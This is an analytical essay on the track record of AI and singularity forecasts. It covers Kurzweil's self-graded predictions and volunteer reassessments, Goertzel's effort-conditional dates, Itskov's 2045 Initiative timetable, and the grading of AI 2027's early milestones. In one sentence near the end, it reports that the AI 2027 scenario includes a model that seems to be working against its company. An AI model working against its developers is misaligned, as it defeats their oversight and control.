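Yudkowsky became reluctant to name years, but Ray Kurzweil has continued to name them and has published grades for his own predictions. Kurzweil was an inventor before he was a futurist, and his inventions include a machine that reads print aloud to blind people. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world he expected in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Volunteers have since checked his predictions for 2009 and 2019.

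### From a curve to a date

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explains that he began collecting data on technology around 1980 because most inventors fail through bad timing. He found that information technology gets cheaper and more powerful at an exponential rate, and named this the law of accelerating returns. When engineers reach the limits of one kind of hardware, they have a strong reason to develop another, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. By his count, Moore's law describes the fifth kind of hardware on this curve, which he traces back to the machines that processed the 1890 US census. The law covers only information technologies, so he does not count slow progress in products such as razors as evidence against it.

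Kurzweil predicts when a milestone will arrive by estimating how much computing it needs and when that much will be affordable. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), an interview about his latest book, he said that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion in his latest data. That is about 54 doublings, or roughly one every year and a half. He had estimated that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second and would happen in 2029. He presumably meant a trillion per dollar, because at that pace three more doublings would raise 135 billion to about a trillion by around 2028.

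The 2045 date for the singularity comes from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument, $1,000 buys about 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world by then spends $1 trillion a year on computing, enough for a billion $1,000 machines. Together they perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys that much. If spending stays the same, the machines bought in one year then have a billion times the computing capacity of humanity.

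The last step requires much faster growth than that recorded since 1939. Going from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> takes 30 doublings, which would each have to take less than six months to fit into about 14 years. At one doubling every year and a half, the step would take 45 years, and the date would fall in the late 2070s. Kurzweil got to the mid-2040s by assuming that the doubling time keeps shrinking, which he calls "doubly exponential" growth.

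Kurzweil extended his law of accelerating returns to biological evolution and the whole history of technology. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) tested whether the law would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. A meteor impact could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, and the ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution, so Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that the law in this broad form was almost certainly wrong. It held up much better when limited to the last fifty years of computing, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped computers improving but left technological civilisation intact.

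### A sample of the predictions

The chapters on 2009 and 2019 describe everyday life in detail, from jewellery to warfare. Kurzweil himself graded the 2009 predictions in the table, and volunteers graded those for 2019. He expects that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and tries to tell it from a person.

| Date | Prediction | Later grade |
|---|---|---|
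| 2009 | People mainly use portable computers | Correct |
| 2009 | People create most text by dictating it to software | Partially correct |
| 2009 | The best supercomputers match the brain's hardware, at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second | Essentially correct |
| 2009 | Engineers have demonstrated autonomous machines built atom by atom | Partially correct |
| 2019 | People use near-unbreakable encryption, but databases still record almost everything they do | Close to true |
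| 2019 | Electronic memory has fully replaced rotating disks | Assessors disagreed widely |
| 2019 | Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected to the eyes | False, unanimously |
| 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test | Open |
| 2045 | The singularity | Open |

Kurzweil also made correct predictions outside these lists. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

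### His own score

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to pick out seven of his 108 predictions. By his count, 89 were entirely correct, 13 more would come true within a few years, three were partially correct, two were about ten years off, and one was wrong but "tongue in cheek anyway". In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the journalist John Rennie calculated this as a 94.4% success rate, which counts the 13 late predictions as correct.

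Kurzweil then published a report reviewing each prediction, of which he now counted 147. He graded 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true in the next year or two. He and his admirers quote a success rate of 86%, which includes those 12. Without them, the rate is 78%. Either way, he graded himself more harshly than he had in his first reply.

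Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. He had predicted that most text would be dictated. He admitted that this had not happened, but graded the prediction partially correct because dictation apps had just become popular on phones. He had also predicted that most users would keep virtual reality environments on their own servers. He marked this correct because of video games, and one of his examples was Microsoft's Kinect, which did not go on sale until 2010.

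### What the volunteers found

Armstrong was dissatisfied with the scores he found online, so he recruited volunteers on LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about the future to assess Kurzweil's 2009 predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the results. Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a different random order, which addressed Kurzweil's complaint that critics picked out the failures. Nine of the eighteen people who signed up did the assessments.

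*Assessing Kurzweil* allowed two extra years, so a prediction for 2009 counted as true if it was true by 2011. Assessors were not to mark a prediction down for being obvious or give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on vague wording. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a word such as "routinely" and whether someone who believed the prediction could have profited from it.

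A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, graded the same list but could choose which statements to judge, so Armstrong and his co-authors trust its results less.

| | Kurzweil's report | Nine volunteers | Youtopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was counted | 147 predictions | 531 judgements | 204 judgements |
| Correct or nearly so | 127 (86%) | 228 (43%) | 30% |
| Partial or undecided | 17 (12%) | 58 (11%) | About 13% |
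| False or nearly so | 3 (2%) | 245 (46%) | 57% |

The nine volunteers' judgements were almost evenly divided between "right" and "wrong". One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, assessed all 172 statements and so supplied about a third of the judgements, but giving every volunteer equal weight hardly changed the result. A reader suggested that the assessors might not know how far technology had come, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's evidence to see how many verdicts they changed. Nobody is known to have run this test.

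### Three disputed verdicts

Some of the gap comes from loose wording. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "cables are disappearing", and that mice, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-range wireless. He graded this correct, pointing out that he had not said the cables would be gone. In a preliminary check of ten predictions, Armstrong called it weakly true, although his own office was full of cables. Another reader thought even that was too generous, since nearly all displays and most mice and printers still had cables. Kurzweil gave more weight to the word "disappearing", which described a real trend, while the others gave more weight to the list of devices, which had not yet become wireless as he predicted.

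Kurzweil also tended to treat a technology's existence as proof that it was common. He predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack their circuits in layers, would be "commonly used" by 2009. He graded this correct because most image sensors and some other specialised chips were made that way. Rennie called them a niche product and cited a market survey that expected them to have only about 6% of the market outside memory chips by 2015. Kurzweil's own report gives almost the same figure for the more advanced kind of stacking, 6% of the whole market by 2015. They agreed on the facts but disagreed about what "commonly" means, and Rennie's reading is closer to ordinary usage.

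Kurzweil read his predictions much more literally when it suited him. He had written that people would also use displays built into eyeglasses, and critics objected that hardly anyone did. He answered that he had never said such displays would be common, and that a few companies already made them and some US Army units used them. He was right about the glasses on the wording alone, but it was inconsistent to hold critics to his exact words there while asking for a relaxed reading of "commonly used" for chips.

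The third kind of dispute is over predictions that came true a few years late. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, by 2009. One critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil called it essentially correct because IBM was already building a machine of that speed, Sequoia, due to start work in 2012. He estimated that Sequoia would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer of late 2010. If speeds double every year, an eightfold shortfall is a three-year delay, so Kurzweil and the critic were describing the same gap. A machine that started in 2012 would have missed even the volunteers' extended deadline.

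Kurzweil argued that he had specified his predictions by decade, not by year, though the passage Rennie quotes begins "It is now 2009." A defender on LessWrong asked how many years late a prediction must be to count as wrong, and how anyone could set that number objectively. Nobody can set it objectively, but a forecaster can state his margin in advance. The margin matters more for Kurzweil than for most people, because he says that inventors fail by getting the timing wrong. Rennie pointed out that anyone who invested in the 1990s in products that depended on self-driving cars or live speech translation could have been in trouble.

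### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The scores also depend on how the graders divided up the text. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers judged these as two statements, and one volunteer recalled marking the first false and the second true. That gives Kurzweil 50% for a paragraph whose only bold claim had failed. Splitting can also lower his score. If three claims depend on a fourth that fails, someone who grades each sentence records four misses instead of the one they would record for the whole paragraph.

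Many of the predictions are also variations on a few trends. Someone who expects chips to get faster can make separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and speech recognition, and most of them will probably turn out right or wrong together. A score of 127 out of 147 is therefore much weaker evidence than 127 independent successes would be.

The percentages also don't show how hard the predictions were. Admirers often praise Kurzweil for foreseeing the popular internet in his 1990 book. Rennie replied that in 1990 "you just needed to be French" to see it coming, because France's Minitel network already let people buy train tickets and chat with strangers through almost three million home terminals. Armstrong and his co-authors were more impressed, and thought 42%, their rounded figure for the volunteers' result, was a good score given how specific many of the 2009 predictions were.

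Settling this would require knowing how many of the predictions ordinary readers would have accepted in 1999. One LessWrong user remembered marking his agreement or disagreement in the margins of the book when he was in high school, and offered to look for his copy. No result is known, and his notes would have shown the views of only one reader.

Armstrong and colleagues advised readers to trust Kurzweil's exponential trends more than his judgement. They inferred from his self-assessment that he does not make good use of feedback. That inference seems fair, because a forecaster who counts nearly all his failed predictions as correct has little reason to change his method.

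### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements from the same book. Thirty-four people made a total of 3,078 judgements, and 24 of those people graded every statement. All the assessors were told to ignore the pandemic and judge the world as it was in 2019.

About half of the judgements were "false" and another 15% "weakly false". Only about 12% were "true", with a further 12% "weakly true". The share that was at least weakly true was therefore about 24%, down from 43% for 2009. The lack of a two-year grace period this time may explain part of the drop, but two more years could hardly have turned half the list from false to true.

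The assessors agreed perfectly on five statements, all about virtual reality and simulated touch, and judged them all false. Kurzweil had expected a fully convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available, and people to use it for medical examinations and for sex, often even when their partner was nearby. He later became more optimistic about this, telling the TED conference in 2005 that images written directly to the retina would provide "full-immersion virtual reality" by 2010.

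Kurzweil's highest-scoring prediction was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defended this prediction, which looks trivial now, by arguing that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. He gave Kurzweil more credit for predicting that privacy would remain a political problem despite strong encryption, with databases recording people's every move.

Two of the failed predictions came true within months. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place remotely, and the pandemic made this happen in 2020. The technology had been good enough for years, roughly as he had expected, but he was wrong about how people would choose to use it.

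People still cited the 86% figure after both assessments. In a review of futurists' records, the programmer Luu quotes Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, as saying that 115 of the 147 predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's" were correct. Those 147 were only Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, so Diamandis presented a score for one year as a score for Kurzweil's career. In March 2026, the Lifeboat Foundation (2026) reposted a video description that credits Kurzweil with an "86% accuracy rate".

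### Ten years early, or at half speed

Some readers of the 2019 results thought Kurzweil might be right about what would happen and wrong only about when. They had heard that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. When someone asked whether this was well established, the reply was a link to a forum thread, so the claim is based on impressions rather than measurement.

If the impression is correct, two simple explanations are that Kurzweil dates everything ten years too early or that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. The table shows when his predictions would come true in each case, counting from 1999.

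| Predictions for | If he is ten years early | If change takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

Under both explanations, the first list comes true in 2019, so the impression that inspired them does not favor either one. The end of 2029 will be a better test, because most of the 105 statements should be true by then if Kurzweil is ten years early. If change runs at half the speed he predicted, the world of 2029 should look like the one he expected in 2014, and most of the list should come true only around 2039. The reader who proposed the half-speed explanation gave it a 25% chance and the ten-year explanation 15%, which leaves a 60% chance that neither is right.

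Armstrong expected neither explanation to hold. He thought some predictions would turn out right, some premature and some simply wrong. He noted that most of the statements, once true, are likely to stay true, so the score should rise over time whichever explanation is correct. A somewhat better score in 2029 would therefore not show that Kurzweil had merely been early.

The record so far suggests that Kurzweil's errors differ by subject. While grading the earlier predictions, one LessWrong commenter came to think that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but was much better on software. After skimming the 2019 list, the commenter thought this seemed even more true of those predictions. For example, carbon nanotube chips were not close to arriving in 2020. But machine translation and glasses that caption speech had started to work in the previous few years, and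 massively parallel neural networks, which many experts would have dismissed in 1999, were widely used. If this pattern continues, AI could reach human level close to Kurzweil's date while his virtual reality predictions are still decades from coming true.

### What he kept in 2024, and the rumour of 2039

*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for artificial general intelligence and 2045 for the singularity, according to a review in JD Supra (2024). Kurzweil said on Science Friday that he saw no reason to change the 2029 date, although artificial general intelligence would probably come sooner. Of the 2045 date, he said, "I'm sticking with that prediction."

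Kurzweil's explanation of 2045 changed. In 2005 he compared the capacity of new machines with that of all human brains. By 2024 he was talking mainly about people connecting their brains to computers in the cloud, and International Business Times quotes him as saying that this would "expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045".

He also told Science Friday that his chart of computing power per dollar was "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". Such a line means that the doubling time is constant, but his 2005 argument for 2045 depended on it shrinking. The new version fits better with his remark in the same interview that the cloud gets twice as fast every year for the same money. Twenty-one annual doublings, from 2024 to 2045, would multiply its power about two million times. The slower rate implied by his chart would multiply it only about 16,000 times.

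Since 2025, people have repeated a claim that Kurzweil moved the singularity to 2039. Clark wrote in November of that year that Kurzweil had "recently modified" his date from 2045, but gave no source. A video description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation says that he had "shaved six years off" his prediction and that humans will begin merging with machines by 2039. Yet it also mentions a millionfold increase in intelligence by 2045, which is what Kurzweil now means by the singularity. The two dates could therefore be for the beginning and completion of the merger. No statement by Kurzweil himself announcing a change has been found, so 2045 remains his last known date.

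### Is 2029 still an early date?

Kurzweil recalls that when he predicted human-level AI by 2029, about a thousand people came to a conference at Stanford to discuss it. He says they agreed it would happen but on average expected it to take a hundred years, and that nobody there thought it would take less than thirty. Compared with the predictions in the previous sections, however, 2029 was not early. Vinge's upper limit was 2030, and Yudkowsky and Clemmensen had named much earlier dates.

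By late 2026, the 2029 date no longer looks early to many AI developers either. Clark quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who guessed that systems "broadly better than all humans at almost all things" would exist by 2026 or 2027. As of October 2026 they do not, but AI systems already do much of the programming and mathematics that critics in 2010 thought would take far longer to automate. This progress is strong evidence against the view that such abilities would take centuries, but weaker evidence for 2029 specifically, because it would also fit 2027 or 2035.

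In 2024 Kurzweil said that his predictions for 2029 had included both a machine that passes the Turing test and one that "can do anything a human can do". The second is harder to achieve, because a machine could pass the test by conversing well and still be unable to run a laboratory or repair a boiler.

He seems to have been partly wrong about how researchers would build such an AI. According to IEEE Spectrum, he expected them to reverse-engineer the human brain first, and critics objected that nobody had any idea how to do that. The critics were right, but the obstacle mattered less than they thought. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learned from huge amounts of text and other data, and their developers did not need a detailed map of the brain.

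### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first long-term wager on the Long Now Foundation's website, and the money, with interest, will go to a foundation of the winner's choice. They negotiated elaborate rules for the test, so a chatbot that fools people in a casual conversation does not settle the bet. As of October 2026 the bet is still open, and nobody is known to have run a test under those rules.

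In a film based on *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil's computer-generated character Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He wrote in 2010 that if this happened, Kapor would win their bet, but Kurzweil's own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". His reason was that Kapor was implying a machine would take centuries longer to pass, if one ever did.

This is reasonable as a comparison of two world views, since a prediction of 2029 is much closer than one of 2300 if the answer turns out to be 2033. But Kapor bet only that no computer would pass by 2029, so someone who expected one to pass in 2035 could have taken his side.

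## Forecasts that depended on effort or funding

Kurzweil's dates assumed only that people would keep buying better computers. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who wrote *The Extropian Creed*, and the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov wanted the world to do much more, and both forecast what could happen if it did. When such a date passes without the event, the forecaster can reply that the effort or money never came.

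### Ten years, if people really tried

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". His talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit was called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", according to the programme that Galili (2007) posted. In 2009 he told the summit that seven years were left, and The New Atlantis (2009) added that the original ten years had applied only if people really tried.

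All three talks imply a date of 2016, which doesn't fit the condition that the singularity needs ten years of real effort. If nobody had started by 2009, it was still ten years away, and the date should have been 2019. Subtracting a year for each year that passed makes sense only if the effort began in 2006. Yet Goertzel ended his 2009 talk by saying that the work needed money and C++ programmers. He may have meant the countdown partly as a joke, but it gave his audience a calendar date, and the singularity had not happened by the end of 2016.

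### How much effort was enough

In October 2010, before the date arrived, Goertzel used *What would it take to move rapidly* (Goertzel, 2010) to answer people who asked whether his research needed a Manhattan Project or something smaller. His minimal team included about ten people, mostly excellent AI programmers, working full-time on AI, and about five other programmers. He wrote that this answer had barely changed in five years, so he must have held roughly the same view when he gave the 2006 talk. He said such a team could make "reasonably fast progress", but did not say it could produce a singularity in ten years, and he thought that far more money might speed things up.

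A funding proposal from about 2013 for OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AI project, projected that 80 scientists and engineers could finish the work in eight years for $80 million, or $125,000 per person per year. Within the first five years, they would build a machine with the general intelligence of a child aged three to five. Even with immediate funding, the project would have ended around 2021. OpenCog's roadmap also at one point put full human-level AI between 2019 and 2021. Goertzel's project was therefore already working towards a date after 2016 before that year arrived.

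Goertzel has since blamed the miss on a lack of effort by humanity as a whole. *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Chace's write-up of a podcast from about 2023, reports his view that humanity hadn't really tried, "and therefore it hasn't happened". Goertzel also asked whether the world could spend on AI the kind of sum that the US government spent after the 2008 financial crisis, which the write-up puts at $4 trillion. That is 50,000 times the OpenCog budget. He gave it as an example of what governments can afford, not as an estimate of what the singularity would cost. But if "really trying" can mean spending anything between those two sums, failure after almost any amount of effort would not count against the forecast.

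In the 2026 interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira suggested that "we didn't try hard enough", and Goertzel replied, "The species certainly didn't." In his view, the people who controlled the resources held back until ChatGPT startled them. Effort was a condition of the original forecast, and Goertzel had put it in the title of his talk nine years before the deadline. A sociologist of religion might call his reply blame-shifting, but he did not invent the condition to explain the failure.

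The predicted event may have changed, though. Goertzel told Shapira that he remembered the title as "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". The 2006 and 2007 titles referred to a positive singularity, which requires machines well beyond human level and a good outcome. Goertzel gave several talks on the theme around that time, so he may have been thinking of a different talk. The two events are also close together for him, because he expects superintelligence to follow human-level AI within months.

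### Could effort have saved thirteen years?

Shapira accepted that a serious effort might have brought human-level AI forward by a few years. But Kurzweil had not made his forecast conditional on effort, and Shapira asked how he had known that people would try just hard enough to reach it in 2029. Goertzel answered that Kurzweil's curves already reflected people's tendency to invest large sums in a technology only after it has been proven.

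On this account, extra effort had to close the gap between 2029 and 2016. Goertzel also told Shapira that AI software gets closer to human abilities as the available computing power gets closer to the brain's. Under Kurzweil's long-run trend, computing power per dollar doubles every year and a half, so it grows about 400-fold in thirteen years. An all-out programme starting in 2006 would have had to make up for that shortfall with faster chips, cleverer algorithms or much more spending. Buying many more computers was possible for a rich government but not for a team of fifteen programmers. The condition is therefore more plausible if it requires effort by the whole species, though that version is also harder to test.

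### Goertzel's dates since 2024

Goertzel has kept giving dates, but he no longer says "ten years". Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years* records an interview from early 2024, and TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’* records another from later that year. Mint's *AI-proof your future with these 3 skills* reports what he told Forbes in 2026.

| Interview | Time to human-level AI | Years implied |
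|---|---|---|
| Koetsier, early 2024 | 3 to 8 years | 2027 to 2032 |
| TechRadar, late 2024 | 3 to 5 years | 2027 to 2029 |
| Mint, 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |
| Shapira, 2026 | 2029, possibly 2027 or 2032 | 2027 to 2032 |

The number of years in Goertzel's forecast has fallen as time has passed, so the date has hardly moved. It now matches Kurzweil's, which Goertzel says he had agreed with all along. If he already agreed with 2029 in 2005, then 2016 was the date he thought people could achieve if they behaved differently, not his estimate of what would probably happen. In January 2026, Goertzel wrote in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, 2026) that "we're not there yet" and that he expected advances to accumulate steadily that year instead of arriving in one dramatic breakthrough.

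He also told Shapira that the species is now really trying, and pointed to the trillion-dollar companies working on AI. The old forecast can therefore be tested again. If the effort began when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the ten years will end in late 2032, which is about the latest he now expects human-level AI. If the forecast fails, he could still say in 2033 that the effort had been too small or misdirected, since he noted that the United States does not yet have a Manhattan Project for AI and thinks that language models need other methods alongside them.

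People may also disagree about whether the event has happened, so Goertzel's forecast will need a definition or a test. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived" with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said something similar. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, responded with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares the model against tests that researchers had proposed and points out that neither man had specified a definition or a test.

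### Itskov's timetable for leaving the body

Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative to free people from the limits of their bodies. ABC News' *Human Immortality in 33 Years Claims Dmitry Itskov's 2045 Initiative* (2012) reports that by August 2012 the initiative had brought together 30 Russian scientists and posted a timetable on its website. Under this timetable, engineers would build a robotic copy of the human body between 2015 and 2020, controlled through a brain-computer interface that turns brain signals into commands. Between 2020 and 2025, they would build an artificial body that could receive a person's brain at the end of life. The Moscow Times (2013) gives 2035 as the date for moving the mind into a computer and 2045 for artificial brains that control hologram bodies.

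In Fight Aging!'s *An Interview With Dmitry Itskov of Russia 2045*, Itskov himself made the forecast conditional, saying there is "a very big chance" of success if the Initiative can launch a global network. A missed date would not refute that forecast, because the network might never launch, and even if it did, success would not be certain. Newspaper readers mostly saw the dates without the condition.

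Itskov soon had reason to doubt that the support would come. In Fortune's *How would you like to invest in immortality* (2013), published that March, he admitted that he had expected everyone to be interested once they saw that the idea was possible. "It was naive thinking," he said. He now believed that without business opportunities nobody would be interested for ten or twenty years, which would cover his first two deadlines. He changed his plan for raising money, but three months later he presented the same dates at the Initiative's congress in New York. Fortune's *This is what the world will look like in 2045* (2013) describes him as putting his own vast resources into the project.

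### What happened by 2020 and 2025

Whether the 2020 step failed depends on which version one reads.

| What would happen by 2020 | Result |
|---|---|
| People can control robots remotely with their brains (The Moscow Times) | True, since prototypes already existed in 2013 |
| A person mentally "occupies" an android and feels some sensation (UPI (2013)) | Depends on how much control and sensation count |
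| A thought-controlled robotic copy of a person becomes "as popular as a car" (Singularity Weblog's *2045*) | False |

The Initiative used a loose standard for when a phase had begun. In June 2013 it said that the first phase, Avatar A, was already under way. At the congress, Nigel Ackland represented this phase by wearing a bionic arm. Robohub's *Dreaming of robot avitars* notes that the arm responded to muscle signals and lacked the direct brain connection that defined the phase. Itskov told Digital Trends that the step was not far off, because science could already transfer four of the senses and he assumed that taste would not be difficult.

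There is much less room to argue that the 2025 step was met, because nobody had moved a living human brain into an artificial body by the end of that year.

Itskov made all of these statements long before either deadline, so they cannot show how he explained missing the dates. He made the remark about naivety to explain why he had changed his approach, rather than as an early excuse, and he still expected to meet the dates. It is unclear whether he later blamed a lack of investors, set new dates or lost interest.

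### What a missed condition does to a forecast

If people never really tried, as Goertzel maintains, his forecast for 2016 is untested rather than refuted. The same condition would also protect a silly forecast, such as immortality by next Tuesday if everyone on Earth works on it, so an untested forecast gives its author no credit. The "therefore" in Chace's account also goes further than the original forecast, because it assumes that effort was the only thing missing.

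A believer can also mistake the failure for evidence that the effort was lacking. Suppose someone trusts a forecaster who says that success has an 80% chance with sufficient effort and a 5% chance without it. Before the deadline, he thinks the effort is as likely to be sufficient as not. The deadline then passes without success. Failure had a 20% chance if the effort was sufficient and a 95% chance if it wasn't, so he should now put the probability of sufficient effort at only 17%. That conclusion is correct given his beliefs, but it relies on the forecast, so he can't use it to defend the forecast. A sceptic who thinks success had a 5% chance either way learns nothing about the effort from the failure.

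Forecasts like these can be tested only if the effort is measured separately. Anyone with access to OpenCog's accounts could find out whether the project ever had 80 staff and $80 million, and for how long, but nobody could check whether humanity had made a sincere effort. The Singularity Institute's 2001 estimate fell between the two, since it depended on funding but named no sum. Even a headcount can leave room for excuses. In his 2010 post, Goertzel asked for ten "of the right people", so he could have blamed any team's failure on having the wrong ones.

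A forecaster who attaches a condition should say how likely it is to be met. With the figures above, if real effort has only a 10% chance, the overall chance of success by the deadline is 12.5%. A listener who remembers only "ten years" would badly misjudge what the forecaster expected. Goertzel told Shapira that his point at the time was that people should be really trying, which makes the talk more of an appeal than a prediction.

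An appeal for money can still include a test that comes before the full term ends. The OpenCog proposal promised a machine with a small child's intelligence within five years. A funder who had paid for the full team and found no such machine by then could have stopped funding the project with three of the eight years left.

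## AI 2027 and the grading of its milestones

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave readers a new test every few months, whereas the OpenCog proposal contained only one before its final deadline. It describes a dated scenario in which AI surpasses people at every mental task by December 2027. As of late 2026, the scenario's main date has not passed, so only the early milestones can be graded. Kokotajlo and colleagues have already graded these twice, and have changed their own forecasts several times, sometimes to earlier dates and sometimes to later ones.

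### A story with dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024. He had written a similar scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and had correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. His mistakes included predicting a rise in AI propaganda. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote up the new scenario, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that this rise never came. Eli Lifland, another co-author, ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the think tank RAND.

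The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. In 2025 it builds record-breaking data centres, while the first AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) bungle much of what they attempt. By early 2026, AI assistants make the company's research on algorithms 50% faster. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to nationalise its AI research, and by the end of the year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, and after that AI takes over improving AI.

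| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work on AI research, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

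In October 2027 a committee has to decide whether to keep using a model that seems to be working against the company. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing, and in the other it slows down and people stay in control. The dates in the table come from the racing ending.

The March 2027 date relied mainly on measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For coding tasks, the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doublings kept getting faster, by March 2027 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person years. AI 2027 warned that its forecast was much less firmly grounded after 2026, because AI would then be speeding up its own development.

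### What 2027 stood for

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. That was in January 2024, and by February 2025 Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. According to Alexander, they kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year (the mode), and "because it would be annoying to change".

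The most likely year in a forecast (the mode) can easily come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 12% chance of happening before 2027, 22% in 2027, 18% in 2028, and less in each later year. The mode is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is a 66% chance that the event won't happen by the end of that year. The median is near the end of 2028, when the total probability reaches 50%.

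At publication, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Alexander gave only a range for himself and the rest of the team, from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about a 20% chance of things going at least that fast. He therefore saw about an 80% chance that 2027 would end without superintelligence, so that outcome would favour a sceptic who was certain of it over him by only 1.25 to 1.

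The scenario itself was less clear. Its authors called it their "best guess" and described the rise from engineer to superintelligence during 2027 as "roughly our median guess". The median was for how long that rise would take once it began, but a reader could easily think it was for the year. In November 2025, seven months after publication, they added a note about modes and medians to the top of the page. Alexander had explained the difference on his blog at the launch, so they did not invent it afterwards.

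### Grading the predictions for 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario, whereas the volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions had judged whether each one was true. A score of 100% means a quantity is on schedule, and 50% means it is growing half as fast as predicted.

OpenAI's valuation shows roughly how the milestones are graded. Investors valued the company at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. Growth that was forecast to take two months took six, so the pace was about a third of the forecast. The result is sensitive to the exact dates, since counting to the end of June and the beginning of October gives almost a half.

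Lifland and Kokotajlo sorted 15 such predictions into categories and combined the category scores, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. They summarised this as roughly 65%. The plain average of the 15 predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and they thought AI's capabilities were a better guide to timing.

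| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The programming score clearly missed the prediction. The best score had been 72%, and *AI 2027* predicted a gain of 13 points, but the actual gain was 2.5. *Checking in on AI-2027* gave a more favorable assessment, noting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in late September, only three points short and a month late. It also credits an earlier model, Opus 4.1, with 80%, while Lifland and Kokotajlo give it 74.5%. The difference probably comes from the test conditions, since developers also publish higher scores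 from runs in which a model makes several attempts at each problem. Another outside check, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, reached the conclusion in its title, although a commenter objected that one of the computer-use tests was badly graded.

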